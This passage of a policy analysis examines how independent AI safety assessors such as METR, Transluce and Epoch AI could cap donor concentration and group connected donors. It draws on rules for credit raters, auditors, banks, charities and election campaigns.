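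The size of the refund is easy to get wrong because the refund also reduces the total. Returning $400,000 would leave the donor's contribution at $1.1 million, which is 20% of the original $5.5 million but almost 22% of the remaining $5.1 million.

By the same formula, a 20% cap lets an assessor accept $1 from one donor for every $4 it gets from others, and a 10% cap lets it accept $1 for every $9. A new assessor with no other income can accept nothing from its first donor, so a revenue cap without a start-up rule would prevent it from ever opening.

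### How many sources, and how equal

A cap of *c* requires at least 1/*c* sources, rounded up, so a 20% cap requires five, a 15% cap seven and a 10% cap ten. The credit rating rule applies to clients that supply 10% *or more*, so ten equal clients would all reach the limit and the agency would need eleven. There are few frontier AI developers, and an assessor paid only by the four companies in METR's pilot could not meet any cap below 25%.

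The largest share does not show how the rest of the money is divided. Economists measure concentration by squaring each share and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by the result gives the effective number of sources, which is the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration.

| Invented assessor | Sum of squared shares | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Five donors at 20% each | 0.20 | 5 |
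| One donor at 20%, eighty at 1% each | 0.048 | about 21 |
| One donor at 60%, four at 10% each | 0.40 | 2.5 |

The first two assessors both meet a 20% cap, but the first loses a fifth of its income whichever donor leaves, and any three of its donors together provide most of its budget. Publishing both the largest donor's share and the effective number of donors would show this difference. Both figures are reliable only if the donors are really separate, and an assessor needs an affiliation map to check that.

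### Limits that organisations use

METR used to accept donations from employees of AI developers, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than 50% of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* confirms that it now bans such gifts. Because the old limit applied to employees as a group, METR could have raised nearly half its money from people who worked at the companies it examined. A ban is easier to explain to outsiders and requires no calculation.

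AVERI states that no single donor provides a majority of its funding. GiveWell's *What If We Have Extra?* sets a much stricter limit of 20% of projected operating expenses from any one person or entity, to protect GiveWell's financial stability and the objectivity of its research. GiveWell passes anything above the limit on to the charitable programmes it supports.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars a credit rating agency from issuing or maintaining a rating for a client that requested it and supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the last financial year. The SEC (2026) explains that such a client could exercise "substantial influence" because the agency would lose so much income if the client left. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2007, some commenters wanted it to let agencies manage this conflict instead. The SEC refused, saying it considered 10% a very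 high threshold.

Financial auditors face more gradual limits, meant to stop them from going easy on clients whose fees they depend on. Under EU Regulation 537/2014, an auditor that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed company, bank or other public-interest entity for three consecutive years must tell that client's audit committee and discuss safeguards. If the fees stay above 15%, the committee may let the auditor continue for at most two more years. The international code of ethics for accountants also sets its threshold at 15%. After two years above it, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before issuing its opinion, and after five years it must normally step down.

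Under US tax law, charities that rely on donations usually have to show that at least a third of their support over five years comes from the public. Gifts from one donor count as public support only up to 2% of the total, unless the donor is a government body or another publicly supported charity. Donors may give more than that, though the 2% figure is often mistaken for a cap. The test separates broadly supported charities from private foundations, which face tighter rules because one family or company often controls them.

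A charity can pass this test while relying heavily on one donor. Suppose it raises $50 million over five years, with $30 million (60%) from one person and the rest from small gifts. Only $1 million of the large donation counts as public support, but the $20 million in small gifts counts in full, so public support comes to 42% and the charity passes comfortably.

| Rule | Limit | If a source exceeds it |
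|---|---|---|
| METR, former rule | Under 50% from all AI company employees together | No published procedure; METR now refuses these gifts |
| AVERI | No donor supplies a majority | No published procedure |
| GiveWell | 20% of projected operating costs from one donor | The excess goes to charitable programmes |
| EU and international auditor rules | 15% of fees from one public-interest client | Disclosure or review, then a deadline for ending the work |
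| Code of Federal Regulations, credit raters | Under 10% of net revenue from one client | The agency may not rate at that client's request |
| US public-support test | 2% of total support counts as public for one donor | The rest of the gift does not help the charity pass |

None of these percentages is a known threshold at which judgement fails. The SEC defended its figure by reasoning about incentives, and its 2026 order cites no measurement showing that ratings get worse at 10%. Strobl and Xia's comparison of credit ratings suggests that bias grows with the amount of business at stake, which would make any single cut-off somewhat arbitrary.

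A designer can instead base the cap on how much income the assessor could lose and keep operating. For example, an assessor might spend $10 million a year, be able to save $500,000 a year without dropping an assessment, and expect to need 18 months to replace a major donor. A $3 million reserve would cover $2 million a year over that period. Together with the savings, the assessor could survive losing $2.5 million a year, which suggests a cap of 25% of its budget. Without the reserve, the cap would be 5%. Developers may warrant a lower cap, since they have the most to gain from a lenient assessment.

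### What happens on a breach

The credit rating agency Egan-Jones shows why a cap needs a written procedure. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Egan-Jones Ratings Company and Sean Egan* (2022), the agency's own forecasts warned in August 2017 that one client might pass 10% of revenue. Egan-Jones kept working for the client, which finished the year at 13.9%. In its accounts, the agency then recorded a $538,000 liability called "excess revenue refundable", which matched the excess over 10%. The SEC found no reasonable basis for expecting that anyone would claim the money. Egan-Jones issued at least 39 more ratings for the client from January to May 2018. It had no written plan for what to do if a client reached the limit. (The agency settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

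In late 2025, Egan-Jones asked for an exemption because an insurance company had ordered an unusually large number of ratings before the end of the year, a situation the agency called unique. The SEC refused in March 2026, and Egan-Jones publicly criticised the decision, as Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports. One of the SEC's reasons was that Egan-Jones mostly gives its ratings privately to the client who pays for them, so outsiders can rarely spot a bad one. The SEC had been more willing to exempt agencies whose ratings were public and often had a second agency's rating beside them. By that reasoning, an AI assessor that relies on confidential evidence should have a stricter cap than one whose tests anyone can repeat.

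The SEC's penalty would not work as well for AI. A bond issuer that loses its rating agency has to find another, but an AI developer may be relieved to lose its assessor. If a breach automatically ended the assessment, a developer paying 19% of the assessor's income could escape scrutiny because another client's departure pushed its share over the limit. Having an outsider check the work would protect readers better.

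The rule should also distinguish an assessor that accepts too much money from one that exceeds the cap because another donor left. A workable clause might read:

> No source may provide more than 20% of budgeted operating costs in a year. Funding includes goods and services, valued at replacement cost. The board checks this limit before it accepts money, and checks each source's share of actual income every quarter. If the assessor accepts too much, it returns the excess within 60 days. If a source's share of income rises above 20% because other income has fallen, the assessor publishes the new share within 30 days, accepts no increase from that source, and has 18 months to bring the share back down to 20%. Until then, an outside reviewer checks every assessment in which the source has an interest.

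### What a cap costs

A cap can slow an assessor's growth. METR has said that its growth depends on recruiting, which is limited partly by fundraising because AI companies offer its candidates very high pay. Kroll, a smaller credit rating agency, told the SEC that the 10% rule would substantially constrain its growth because few issuers sold the kind of mortgage-backed securities it rated. METR was asking for donations and Kroll for an exemption, so both had an interest in making the constraint sound serious, but a cap could plausibly slow growth in this way.

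Smaller gifts also take more work to raise. Under a 20% cap, an assessor that could have funded itself with one $10 million grant needs at least five funders, each with its own application, reporting dates and questions. Senior researchers often have to answer those questions, which leaves them less time for assessments.

A cap may also require an assessor to turn money away. From 2018 to 2023, GiveWell moved more than $140 million of unrestricted donations into grants under its cap and its policy on reserves, more than twice its operating expenses over those years. The cap probably did GiveWell little harm, because the money still went to causes it supports and it had plenty for its operations. But an AI assessor that has to refuse $5 million may have to do fewer assessments.

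Funding caps are hardest for new organisations to meet. When AVERI launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of operations, Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Under a 20% cap, no donor could have supplied more than $1.5 million of that $7.5 million. AVERI's looser standard allowed one donor to supply nearly half, which is a lot of influence, but a new organisation may have to accept that to open at all.

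### Why a donor below the cap can still be decisive

A cap limits a donor's share of funding, but the harm from losing that donor also depends on the assessor's reserves and fixed costs. Consider an assessor that has no reserve and spends $10 million a year, including $9 million on salaries and leases it cannot quickly cancel. If a donor who gives 15% leaves, the remaining $8.5 million will not cover those commitments, and the assessor could become insolvent. Another assessor might lose a 30% donor and only have to postpone a few projects.

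Restricted grants are another weak point. A donor who supplies 8% of the budget may pay for the whole cybersecurity team, and so decide whether the assessor examines cyberattacks at all. GiveWell dealt with this in 2013 by distinguishing core work, which it would have to continue after a split from Good Ventures, from temporary work, which it could stop. It planned to raise about 80% of the core budget from other donors, and to let Good Ventures pay for more of the temporary work, such as hiring specialist consultants. It counted general research staff as core because losing them would do lasting damage. An AI assessor could apply the cap separately to each team it could not do without.

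A small gift can also matter because other donors copy the giver. If a respected foundation with technical staff stops supporting an assessor, smaller donors may assume that the foundation found something wrong. The formula cannot account for this, but an assessor can ask its other donors whether they would keep giving if the foundation stopped.

### Reserves, longer grants and phased caps

Reserves address the danger most directly. GiveWell (2011), in a policy it last updated in 2024, aims to have enough assets to cover 12 months of costs at every point in the next 12 months. With costs of $30,000 a month and no new income expected, it would need $720,000 today, enough for two years. If it expected $500,000 in six months, it would need only $510,000. Under the same rule, an assessor that spends $10 million a year and has no assured income would need $20 million.

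A reserve protects an assessor best when no donor is very large. If an assessor spends $10 million a year, a $3.6 million reserve would cover the loss of an 18% donor for two years, but the loss of a 60% donor for only about seven months. A large donor can help by paying into the reserve instead of the annual budget. This gives the donor much less power than giving the same amount each year, as long as the donor has no right to take the money back or decide how the assessor uses it. The cap could then apply only to the donor's contribution to running costs.

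Multi-year unrestricted grants also help, because the donor cannot respond to a report it dislikes by stopping next year's payment. The pressure returns at renewal, so an assessor with three large grants should try to have them end in different years.

GiveWell and Good Ventures also discussed a guaranteed payment if they split. GiveWell concluded that a sufficiently precise agreement would partly reduce the risk of a sudden loss of funding, but at a much higher cost to Good Ventures, and that it would do nothing to keep GiveWell accountable to its other donors. An AI assessor might still want such a guarantee while it has only one major funder. For example, a funder that leaves could owe half of its usual grant for one more year.

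Phased caps deal with the start-up problem. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemption of Kroll Bond Rating Agency, Inc* (2013) allowed Kroll to get up to 25% of its revenue from one client in 2013 and 2014. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary, Limited, and Conditional Exemption of Kroll Bond Rating Agency* (2015) lowered this to 19.5% for 2015 and 2016 and set the exemption to end in January 2017. While exempt, Kroll had to disclose its dependence on a large client, its compliance officer had to check samples of the ratings it gave to its largest clients, and its chief executive had to certify quarterly that the firm had followed its conflict rules.

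The phases lasted longer than planned. The SEC first granted Kroll an exemption for its entry into the market in 2011 and extended it twice. Luis Aguilar, then an SEC commissioner, complained that the exemptions for Kroll and another agency had no clear timetable for compliance, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Commissioner Aguilar Issues Statement Warning the Rating Agencies*. An AI assessor could write deadlines for lowering its limit into its founding documents, for instance to 50% by the end of the second year, 35% by the end of the third and 20% by the end of the fifth.

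Boards can also raise a cap. GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) announced that Good Ventures could cover 50% of the project's costs, which had grown to about half of GiveWell's operating expenses. The limit for GiveWell's charity recommendations stayed at 20%, so Good Ventures could pay for about 35% of the whole organisation. GiveWell explained the change publicly, and its current limit is 20% for every funder. Even so, a cap that a board can raise when it becomes inconvenient protects an assessor less than one that takes a supermajority or several months' notice to change.

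A matching grant can have the cap built in. A donor who pays $1 for every $4 from others will never supply more than 20% of the total, and the match gives the assessor a reason to look for other support. But if another donor withdraws $2 million, the matching donor's payment falls by $500,000, so the assessor loses the same $2.5 million as it would under a strict refund rule. A minimum payment in bad years would reduce the loss.

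### Testing a cap on AI safety philanthropy

AI safety philanthropy is so concentrated that any of these rules would be hard to meet. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving, whose main funder is Good Ventures, has directed 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. The estimate is rough, and the article gives the same figure, $336 million, for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants since 2017 and for its grants to all causes since 2011, which cannot both be right. But Coefficient Giving has itself called for more funders in the field. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organisation that Coefficient Giving declined to fund, said there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them."

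Suppose one funder supplies 35% of the money in a field and every organisation adopts a 20% cap. The other funders provide 65%, so the large funder may add at most a quarter of that, or about 16%. It could not give the remaining 19%. If the large funder's share were between 30% and 40%, the field would lose between an eighth and a quarter of its money unless other funders gave more. That is the smallest possible loss, because it assumes that the others spread their gifts perfectly. The estimate covers safety research in general, and funding for assessors may be more or less concentrated.

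Epoch AI, which has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, is a useful test case because it publishes dates and amounts for most large gifts. Coefficient Giving gave $26.1 million of the donations listed for 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000. Coefficient Giving's share of the listed amounts was about 98%, up from 86% in 2025, and the effective number of donors was 1.05. These figures leave out client fees and gifts under $70,000. The largest grant, from October, may cover several years, but spreading it over three would lower the share only to 94%. Epoch AI would have needed about $104 million from other sources to accept all $26.1 million under a cap of 20% of one year's revenue.

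Some assessors have spread their funding more widely. METR lists many supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, but gives no amounts, so readers cannot calculate the largest funder's share. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal funders, including Coefficient Giving, but not the amount each gave. A 20% cap requires at least five funders, and five are enough only if they all give the same amount.

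An immediate 20% cap would shrink most AI assessors' work more than it would free them from their largest donor. A schedule with dates for reaching the cap would be more realistic, with the largest donor paying into a reserve or a pooled fund while the assessor looks for other donors. The assessor should publish its largest donor's share of the budget every year from the start, because a donor who supplies 90% in the first year is much less worrying if that share falls to 60% in the second.

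## Counting connected donors as one

A donor can get around an assessor's funding cap by giving under several names. Suppose the cap is $2 million and the donor wants to give $5 million. The donor's foundation gives $2 million, a spouse gives $1.5 million, and the last $1.5 million goes through a charity that passes on other people's money. The assessor's accounts then list three donors, each within the cap.

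Connected donors often aren't trying to evade the funding cap. Wealthy people keep charitable money in several places for tax reasons, and friends who share an outlook tend to support the same organisations. The assessor is just as exposed whatever the motive, because one person's change of mind could stop several payments at once. It therefore needs an affiliation map that shows which donors belong to the same group before it applies the cap.

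### How one donor becomes several

The simplest ways around a funding cap use foundations and relatives. A founder can set up a second foundation with different trustees, or give money to adult children who each donate up to the limit. An employer can ask staff to donate and repay them through bonuses, which makes them straw donors, people who give someone else's money under their own names.

Donor-advised funds are harder to classify. A donor pays money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction and later recommends where the money should go. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Instructions for Schedule D (Form 990)* (2024) define the account as one that the sponsor owns and controls, and over which the donor has, or reasonably expects to have, advisory privileges. Sponsors usually follow the donor's advice. An assessor that records only the sponsor's name can count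 a founder's foundation and the founder's donor-advised fund as separate donors, or count two strangers as one donor because they use the same sponsor.

Regranting bodies collect money from donors and choose the recipients themselves. They may decide independently, but if one donor supplies most of their money, that donor can end their grants by leaving. Other conduits only pass gifts on, such as every.org, a donation platform that METR recommends to its donors and that forwards their gifts in unrestricted batches. METR bans gifts from frontier company employees, so it still has to learn who gave.

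### Drawing up the map

Nobody who raises money for the assessor should draw its map, since every connection they find may cost it a gift. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, and such a firm could map donors too. The work has seven steps:

1. Collect a declaration with each gift. The donor states whose money it is, who advised or requested the gift, whether anyone will repay it, who employs the donor, and whether the donor has a large holding in an AI developer.
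2. Trace the money to its original source. The assessor asks each conduit who funded it and in what proportions. If the money passed through two pools, the assessor multiplies the shares. A founder who supplied 70% of one fund, which supplied half of a second, is the source of 35% of any gift from the second.
3. Record the ties among donors, developers and the assessor's own people, with a date and a document for each. These include ownership, board seats, marriages, jobs and grants.
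4. Apply the tests for joining donors, and write down the reason for each decision.
5. Add up what each group gives, including goods and services, and compare the total with the cap.
6. Review the map every year, and again before accepting a large new gift.
7. Hear appeals from anyone who thinks a decision is wrong.

Banks use a similar procedure to find out which of their borrowers would fail together. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Definitions and application*, part of the international standard on large exposures, requires a bank to look for economic dependence whenever its exposure to one client exceeds 5% of its Tier 1 capital. Tier 1 capital is the money available to absorb losses while the bank stays in business. An assessor could check who controls every donor, and investigate the finances of those who give more than 5% of the assessor's budget.

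A size threshold can miss connected donors, though. If sixty employees of one company each give $20,000 to an assessor with a $10 million budget, each gift is only 0.2% of the budget, but together they make up 12%. US election campaigns have to report the employer of anyone who gives them more than $200, and an assessor can also ask for donors' employers on its donation form.

In banking, an appeal usually comes from a bank that wants its supervisor to treat two borrowers as separate. *Challenges in supervising banks' large exposures* (Pozdyshev, Svoronos and van Zyl, 2023) describes the common steps. The bank submits its evidence, the supervisor's staff analyse and question it, a senior panel decides, and the bank receives written reasons that it can challenge. Exemptions often expire unless the bank renews them. An assessor's managers and donors will also mostly want connected donors to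 be counted separately, so staff and outsiders should have the right to ask the panel to group donors who are listed separately on the map.

### Three tests for joining donors

Donors under *common control* count as one when the same person or people can decide what each of them gives. A majority of votes, the power to appoint most of a board, or a veto over major decisions is normally enough to show control. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* use the term "brother/sister" for organisations under the same controller. An assessor should also apply the test to donor-advised funds. The sponsor legally owns the fund, so the assessor could otherwise miss the person whose advice the sponsor follows.

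Under *common source of money*, or look-through, the assessor counts gifts together if they originated with the same person, whoever chose the recipient. In the proportional version, the assessor attributes to that person only the share of a conduit's money that the person supplied, but attributes the whole gift if the person earmarked it, controls the conduit or provides money the conduit could not do without.

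*Shared financial exposure* connects donors who have large financial stakes in the same assessed company. Even if they have never met, they have a common reason to prefer a mild report, because one that cut the company's value by a tenth would make them all poorer.

The exposure test needs a minimum holding, because almost anyone with a pension owns a little Google stock. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* excludes shares held through diversified funds from its definition of direct equity. A designer could add a threshold, such as a tenth of the donor's wealth in one company.

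### One budget, counted several ways

Consider an assessor with a $10 million budget and a 20% cap, so that no donor may give more than $2 million. It receives:

- $1.8 million from a foundation;
- $1.5 million from the donor-advised fund of the foundation's founder;
- $1.0 million from a regrantor that gets 70% of its money from the founder;
- $1.2 million from employees of a company in which the founder holds a large stake;
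- $4.5 million from unrelated donors, none of them near the limit.

Every donor passes alone. Widening the tests changes the result:

| What the assessor counts as the founder's group | Total | Share of budget | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation alone | $1.8m | 18% | None |
| Common control: add the donor-advised fund | $3.3m | 33% | $1.3m |
| Common source: add 70% of the regrantor's gift | $4.0m | 40% | $2.0m |
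| Shared exposure: add the employees | $5.2m | 52% | $3.2m |
| The same, with the regrantor's gift in full | $5.5m | 55% | $3.5m |

The assessor is in breach even under the narrowest test, so disputing whether the regrantor or the employees belong in the group would not change that finding. The wider tests change how much money the assessor has to replace and how diversified its funding looks. If the unrelated money comes from 45 equal donors and the employees count as one donor, the effective number of donors is about 12 before grouping and fewer than four when the group counts as a single donor giving 52%.

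Proportional look-through counts $700,000 of the regrantor's $1.0 million gift as the founder's, which is the amount the founder supplied. But if the founder stopped giving and the regrantor closed, the assessor would lose the whole $1.0 million. A cap is supposed to let an assessor survive losing a funder, so it makes sense to count the whole gift as the founder's (full look-through) when the regrantor depends on the founder for most of its money and could not replace it.

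### What banks have learned about connected borrowers

Those two conditions come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which treats borrowers as one if the failure of one would very likely cause the others to fail. A bank may not have more than 25% of its Tier 1 capital at risk in such a group. The bank must assume that one borrower controls another if it holds more than half of the other's votes. It must also consider signs of dependence, including whether one borrower gets at least half its receipts from another and whether both rely on the same irreplaceable lender for most of their funding.

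A bank that finds borrowers are linked by control must persuade its supervisor if it wants to treat them as separate. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2025) expects banks to send it their analysis in these exceptional cases. An assessor could put the same burden of proof on anyone who wants to count connected donors separately.

The exposure test has a partial precedent in the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on connected clients* (2026). In one of the guidelines' examples, three borrowers depend on a fourth company to which the bank has lent nothing. The three still form a group, even though they don't depend on each other. The same reasoning could group three donors whose wealth is mostly shares in one AI developer, even if that developer gives the assessor nothing.

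The guidelines leave out risks that affect a whole industry or region. By that reasoning, ten foundations with ordinary technology holdings would not count as one donor. But a bank is concerned only with whether it will be repaid, so its rules would not cover an investor who could comfortably afford to lose a $500 million stake. An assessor should still take that stake into account, because the investor would prefer not to lose it.

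These rules are old and detailed, but banks still miss connections. Pozdyshev and colleagues interviewed ten supervisory authorities, and most said they had limited capacity to challenge a bank's decisions about which borrowers were connected. Some described borrowers that one bank had grouped together and other banks had not. Pozdyshev and colleagues add that connections may be minimised, under-reported or partly hidden, deliberately or not. Supervisors depend on what banks tell them, much as readers of an assessor's annual report depend on what the assessor tells them.

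Even an assessor that groups its own donors perfectly may not know how much they give to other assessors. Archegos, a firm that managed one family's money, built up huge positions through several banks, none of which knew how much it had with the others. When it defaulted in 2021, Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion. Similarly, a donor could stay under the cap at every AI assessor while supplying a third of the field's money. Pozdyshev and colleagues suggest a shared database of connected borrowers, which supervisors could use to compare what different banks report. Assessors could keep a similar register of donor groups, perhaps through the AI Evaluator Forum.

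### Charity and election rules

The US public-support test for charities counts one donor's giving as public only up to 2% of the charity's total support. It treats a donor and their spouse, parents, children and grandchildren as one donor, along with any company in which they together hold more than 35% of the votes. Brothers and sisters count separately, so two siblings who inherited the same fortune can each have their own 2% limit.

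Donor-advised funds open a wider gap because their sponsors are usually publicly supported charities, whose gifts are exempt from the 2% limit. The charity in the earlier example, which raised $30 million of its $50 million from one person, had public support of 42%. If that $30 million had come through a donor-advised fund, the charity could have reported 100%. In Notice 2017-73, the US Treasury and the IRS said they were considering a rule that would attribute the gift to the person who gave the money to the fund. An assessor can adopt that rule for its own cap without waiting for them.

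US election law deals most directly with deliberate evasion, because donors have faced contribution limits since the 1970s. The law treats political committees as affiliated if the same company, union or person sets up, finances or controls them, and affiliated committees share one limit. For example, if a parent company's committee and its subsidiary's committee could each give a candidate $5,000 separately, they can give only $5,000 between them as affiliates.

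The law also covers gifts made through intermediaries. If a donor earmarks money for a candidate and sends it through an intermediary, the gift counts against the donor's limit, and the intermediary has to report who the donor was. If the intermediary influenced the choice of candidate, the gift counts against its limit as well. It would be sensible to treat regrantors the same way. In the example above, $700,000 of the regrantor's gift would count against the limit for the founder's group, and the full $1.0 million would count against the regrantor's own limit. The shares would add up to more than 100%, but this does no harm because the assessor checks each limit separately.

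Election law also bans giving in someone else's name, letting someone else give in one's own name, and knowingly accepting such a gift. It treats couples more generously than the charity rule does, because each spouse has a full limit even if only one of them has an income. An assessor worried about losing its funding should follow the charity rule, since both spouses can easily stop giving at the same time.

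The ban on straw donors has not stopped them. In 2023 two executives of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, Ryan Salame and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty to charges that included making political donations in their own names with money from Alameda, FTX's sister company. FTX was also a significant funder of AI safety work, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that its collapse removed roughly $32 million a year from the field. Prosecutions reveal only the schemes that someone uncovered, so they don't show how common the practice is. But these donors went ahead despite the risk of prison, whereas donors who evade an assessor's cap would risk only having their gift returned. The assessor should therefore make donors' declarations part of the grant contract and reserve the right to publish any false statement.

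### What AI assessors count now

Transluce's published policy comes closest to defining a group of connected donors. It covers developers of publicly available frontier models and affiliated organisations "governed substantially by the same body or individuals", such as the OpenAI Foundation. Because the test is common control, it would not cover a foundation that depends financially on a developer's shares but has its own board.

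In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. It received nothing from the developers themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. Few assessors publish such useful figures. Counting each donor separately can miss this kind of concentration. If Transluce capped donations from each company's employees, as a group, at 20% of revenue, it would have to give up $15 of every $100 it raised. It could keep only $17 of the $32 from Anthropic employees, which is 20% of the remaining $85.

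The percentages don't show how many people gave. Fifty Anthropic employees who each supplied less than 1% would be unlikely to stop giving at the same time, but one employee who supplied 30% could cause a budget crisis by stopping. Transluce also counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so it would leave out someone who had resigned a week earlier and kept all their equity. It could fix both problems by publishing the largest percentage that came from one person and including former employees who still hold equity.

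Adding the two companies' employees together, to make 38%, would be a mistake for most purposes. A harsh report on Anthropic may help OpenAI, so the two groups have opposing interests in it. They share an interest only in findings that affect the whole industry, such as a recommendation to slow development.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and Transluce holds none in any developer. Neither rule covers donors' shares, which can directly affect an assessor's income. If a donor promises 10,000 shares a year and the price is $100, the assessor can expect $1 million a year, but if the price falls by 40%, it gets only $600,000. An assessor should ask for a fixed sum in cash and immediately sell any shares it receives.

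METR's case is harder because the money passes through more intermediaries. *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* (Bruno, 2026) reports that METR raised $71 million in six months. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned its links to investors connected with Anthropic. METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges traces that programme's money to Coefficient Giving, whose main funders invested in Anthropic, and suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

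Look-through avoids most of that dispute because the common-source test does not depend on anyone's intent. If the $10 million was part of the $71 million and Coefficient Giving paid for the whole programme, METR should attribute 14% of the money it raised to Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving paid for half, the figure is 7%. Neither share alone would exceed a 20% cap, but METR would have to add whatever Coefficient Giving had put into the other pooled funds that support METR. Proof of an understanding would matter only for deciding whether to attribute the whole grant to Coefficient Giving.

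The EBA guidelines also help decide where such a chain should stop. A borrower's financial trouble spreads down to the companies it controls, but up to its owner only if the owner is dependent too. The RAND programme could therefore belong to Coefficient Giving's donor group without RAND joining.

Some regrantors make it easy to trace a grant to its original donor. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists $548,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including $428,000 in matching money, and names Jaan Tallinn as the source. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. An assessor that received such a grant could attribute it to Tallinn and record his investment in Anthropic as a financial exposure.

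Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first but has cut its score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic may deserve to rank first, and the lower score is hard to explain as favouritism. Comparing SaferAI's ratings with those of an organisation whose funders have no stake in Anthropic would be more informative than either the ranking or the lower score.

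### Bak-Coleman's map and the replies to it

Bak-Coleman's November 2026 map of evaluators, charities and AI investors comes in two versions. The detailed one links individual connections to their sources, and the simpler one leaves out most of the people. The map includes career moves as well as money. Page Hedley, for example, worked at OpenAI, at a university research centre supported by effective altruist donors and at the funder Longview Philanthropy before leading Guidelight, one of the forum's members. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build the map, calls it incomplete and asks readers to report errors.

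The map is a good start on the third step of the procedure, recording ties, but it does not carry out the fourth. A line between two organisations may represent a controlling founder, a small grant from years ago or a former employee, and only some of these would put two donors in the same group. None of the three tests groups donors because someone has worked for both.

Defenders of the field can reply that the gifts were unrestricted, as Transluce's were. This matters a good deal, because a donor who pays for general costs cannot confine the assessor to convenient subjects, but the donor can still decline to give again. Banks have made a similar argument. One *Response to consultation on Guidelines on Connected Clients* argued that a controlling owner should not create a group if it explicitly declines to use its rights and poses no risk of spreading a default. The Basel rules start from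 the rights themselves and let a bank show in exceptional cases that they don't matter. The same approach suits donors, because it is easier for them to change their minds about using a power than to give it up.

Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. People often treat these as the same, but selling and donating have different effects. Someone who sells the shares and invests the proceeds widely is no longer exposed to the company, whereas giving them to a foundation ends the donor's personal profit but makes the foundation's grants depend on the share price.

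Good Ventures may be a very large example. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claims in a social media post that Good Ventures' Anthropic shares rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later and make up most of its portfolio. If that is roughly right, the foundation has a strong financial interest in Anthropic, although nobody can spend the gains privately. It does not follow that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", as Bass also claims. A funder's stake in a company does not give the company control over the funder's grants, and METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its supporters, though its list is incomplete.

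Shared funding is not control, but it can still be a reason to count two donors as one. The EBA does not require a bank to treat two borrowers as connected because they use the same lender, as long as they could easily find another. Donors to AI assessors have few other funders to turn to when one funder supplies about a third of the field's money. Two regrantors that depend on that funder may choose their grants independently for years and still have to stop in the same month if it withdraws.

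Bak-Coleman answers all these replies by saying that the public still has to find the structure credible. That is a fair demand, but in any small profession an affiliation map will have many lines and look suspicious. Publishing the total given by each group of connected donors would give the public something better to judge. The map could look the same whether investors in Anthropic had supplied 8% of an assessor's money or 60%, but readers would reasonably react differently to the two figures.

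### Joining too many donors

A test can also be too broad. Suppose ten foundations each supply 10% of an assessor's budget, and all of them own some shares in AI companies. An exposure test without a threshold would count them as one donor supplying the whole budget. The assessor could never meet its cap, and the map would no longer help it see which funder it depended on.

Banks raised this problem when the EBA proposed to widen the use of its dependency tests. The European Banking Federation warned in its *Response to consultation on the scope of the draft Guidelines* that the number of groups might rise substantially, and argued that a bank should group only clients that really do constitute a single risk. The principle is sound, even though the federation's members had an interest in avoiding the extra work. An assessment body should likewise count donors as one only when something specific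 would make them leave together or want the same result.

The problem will probably grow, because Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates could total $37.8 billion. If much of this goes to AI safety while still in Anthropic shares, a strict exposure test could count a large part of the field's philanthropy as one source. The founders would count as seven sources if they sold their shares first, unless they decided on their gifts together.

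One solution is to give the tests different consequences. Control and common source affect whether the assessor can survive a donor's departure, so those totals should always count towards the cap. Exposure matters mainly when the assessor examines the company involved. In the example, the founder's group would count as 40% for the cap, and the assessor would have to bring that down to 20%. When assessing the company in which the founder holds shares, the assessor would publish the 52% figure in its report and have an outside reviewer check the findings.

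This approach lets an exposed donor give more than a strict rule would. An assessor that mostly examines one developer might need the strict rule. But a 20% cap is already hard to meet in this field, and an assessor that had to replace $3.2 million instead of $2.0 million might abandon its cap. Personal interests among the assessor's staff need separate rules on disclosure and recusal.

### Anonymous gifts and privacy

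An outsider cannot complete the map from public records. US charities generally have to tell the IRS who gave them $5,000 or more, according to the agency's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), but the IRS withholds certain contributor information from the version it publishes. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* used Redwood Research's filing to show that the organization's income had vanished, but the filing did not show which donors had stopped giving. The assessor therefore has to do the mapping itself, and someone outside it has to check the totals.

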